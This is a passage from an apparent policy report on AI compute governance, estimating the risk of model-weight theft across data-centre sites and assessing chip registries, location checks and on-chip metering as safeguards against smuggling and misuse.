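The comparison assumes that a single site is no more likely to be robbed than each of the ten. A single site might attract more spy agencies, though it could also afford better guards. It would be as risky as the ten sites together if its yearly chance of being robbed were about 9.6 per cent, nearly ten times the chance at any one of them.

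The answer also changes if the sites' risks are linked. For example, all ten sites might run the same flawed software or face the same foreign intelligence service. In the extreme case, an attacker who can rob one site can rob them all, so ten sites are no riskier than one. The table includes a middle case, in which about half of each site's yearly risk comes from an event that hits every site at once.

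| Assumption | Ten sites, ten years | One site, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 63% | 10% |
| About half of the risk shared | 42% | 10% |
| All of the risk shared | 10% | 10% |
| Independent risks, but only one stolen model in five is usable | 18% | 2% |

Linked risks look better in the table only because each site's own risk stays at 1 per cent. An attacker gains more from a flaw that every site shares, and so will work harder to find it. An attacker who exploits a shared flaw may also take ten models instead of one, which matters if the sites were working on different things.

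The last row covers a stolen model that needs scarce chips. If only one thief in five can get enough of them, the yearly chance of a harmful loss at each site falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. This also assumes that each thief's access to chips is independent of the others'. If all the likely thieves worked for one government, they would either all have the chips or all lack them.

A shortage of chips may offer less protection than that row suggests, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. The MIRI draft leaves up to 16 H100s unregistered, and at 80 gigabytes each they have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model. A shortage would limit how many copies a thief could run and make it hard to train a better model, but it might not stop the thief from running the stolen one.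 The 660,000 H100-equivalents already smuggled into China would be enough for about 41,000 copies. The thief can also keep the file until chips become cheaper.

### Registries, location checks and on-chip metering

Most proposals to stop these leaks focus on chips because chips are the part officials can count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposed a worldwide chip registry, records of every transfer, checks on chips' locations after sale, and hardware that stops working when it reaches a FLOP limit. It acknowledged that some of these measures were not yet ready to use, particularly those that require changes to the chips.

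| Safeguard | What officials would learn | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and which ones are missing | Possible with existing technology, but needs laws and inspectors |
| Location checks | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner claims | Early software exists, and its use is voluntary |
| On-chip metering | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research and development |

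A chip registry is the closest equivalent to drug accounting. Manufacturers already know how many chips they sell and, at least for the first sale, to whom. It is harder to track later sales and visit data centres to check that the chips are still there. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, a registry would presumably have listed a front company as the owner, so the entry would have helped only if someone had checked in person.

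Location checks could make some of those visits unnecessary. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. The checks would have to be compulsory, because smugglers would not install the software voluntarily. Even then, the checks would not show what the chip was computing or for whom.

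On-chip metering would deal with that gap, but it is the furthest from use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and put metering in the third category, "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without a working prototype. In one design, 10,000 small security blocks on each chip would count down an allowance as the chip worked and stop the chip when the allowance ran out. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area.

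H100s already have counters that track their operations. But engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. They might be adequate for domestic rules that companies are willing to follow.

Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it. If manufacturers began in early 2027, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Most chips sold before then would lack it. According to Epoch AI, the world already had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025.

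Until then, inspectors would have to rely on evidence from outside the chip, such as electricity use and cloud companies' billing records. In one set of tests, software that analysed such signals recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But when training is rare, many of the jobs it flags would be false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 large computing jobs were AI training and the software was right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds, it would flag about 48 training jobs and about 48 others. Nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to disguise their work.

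Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. He also argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves a trace, as it does with the seals nuclear inspectors use. Turkish poppy inspectors rely on the same principle when they check pods for cuts. This would work for AI chips only if inspectors could enter data centres to examine them, and American export controls give nobody that right in China.
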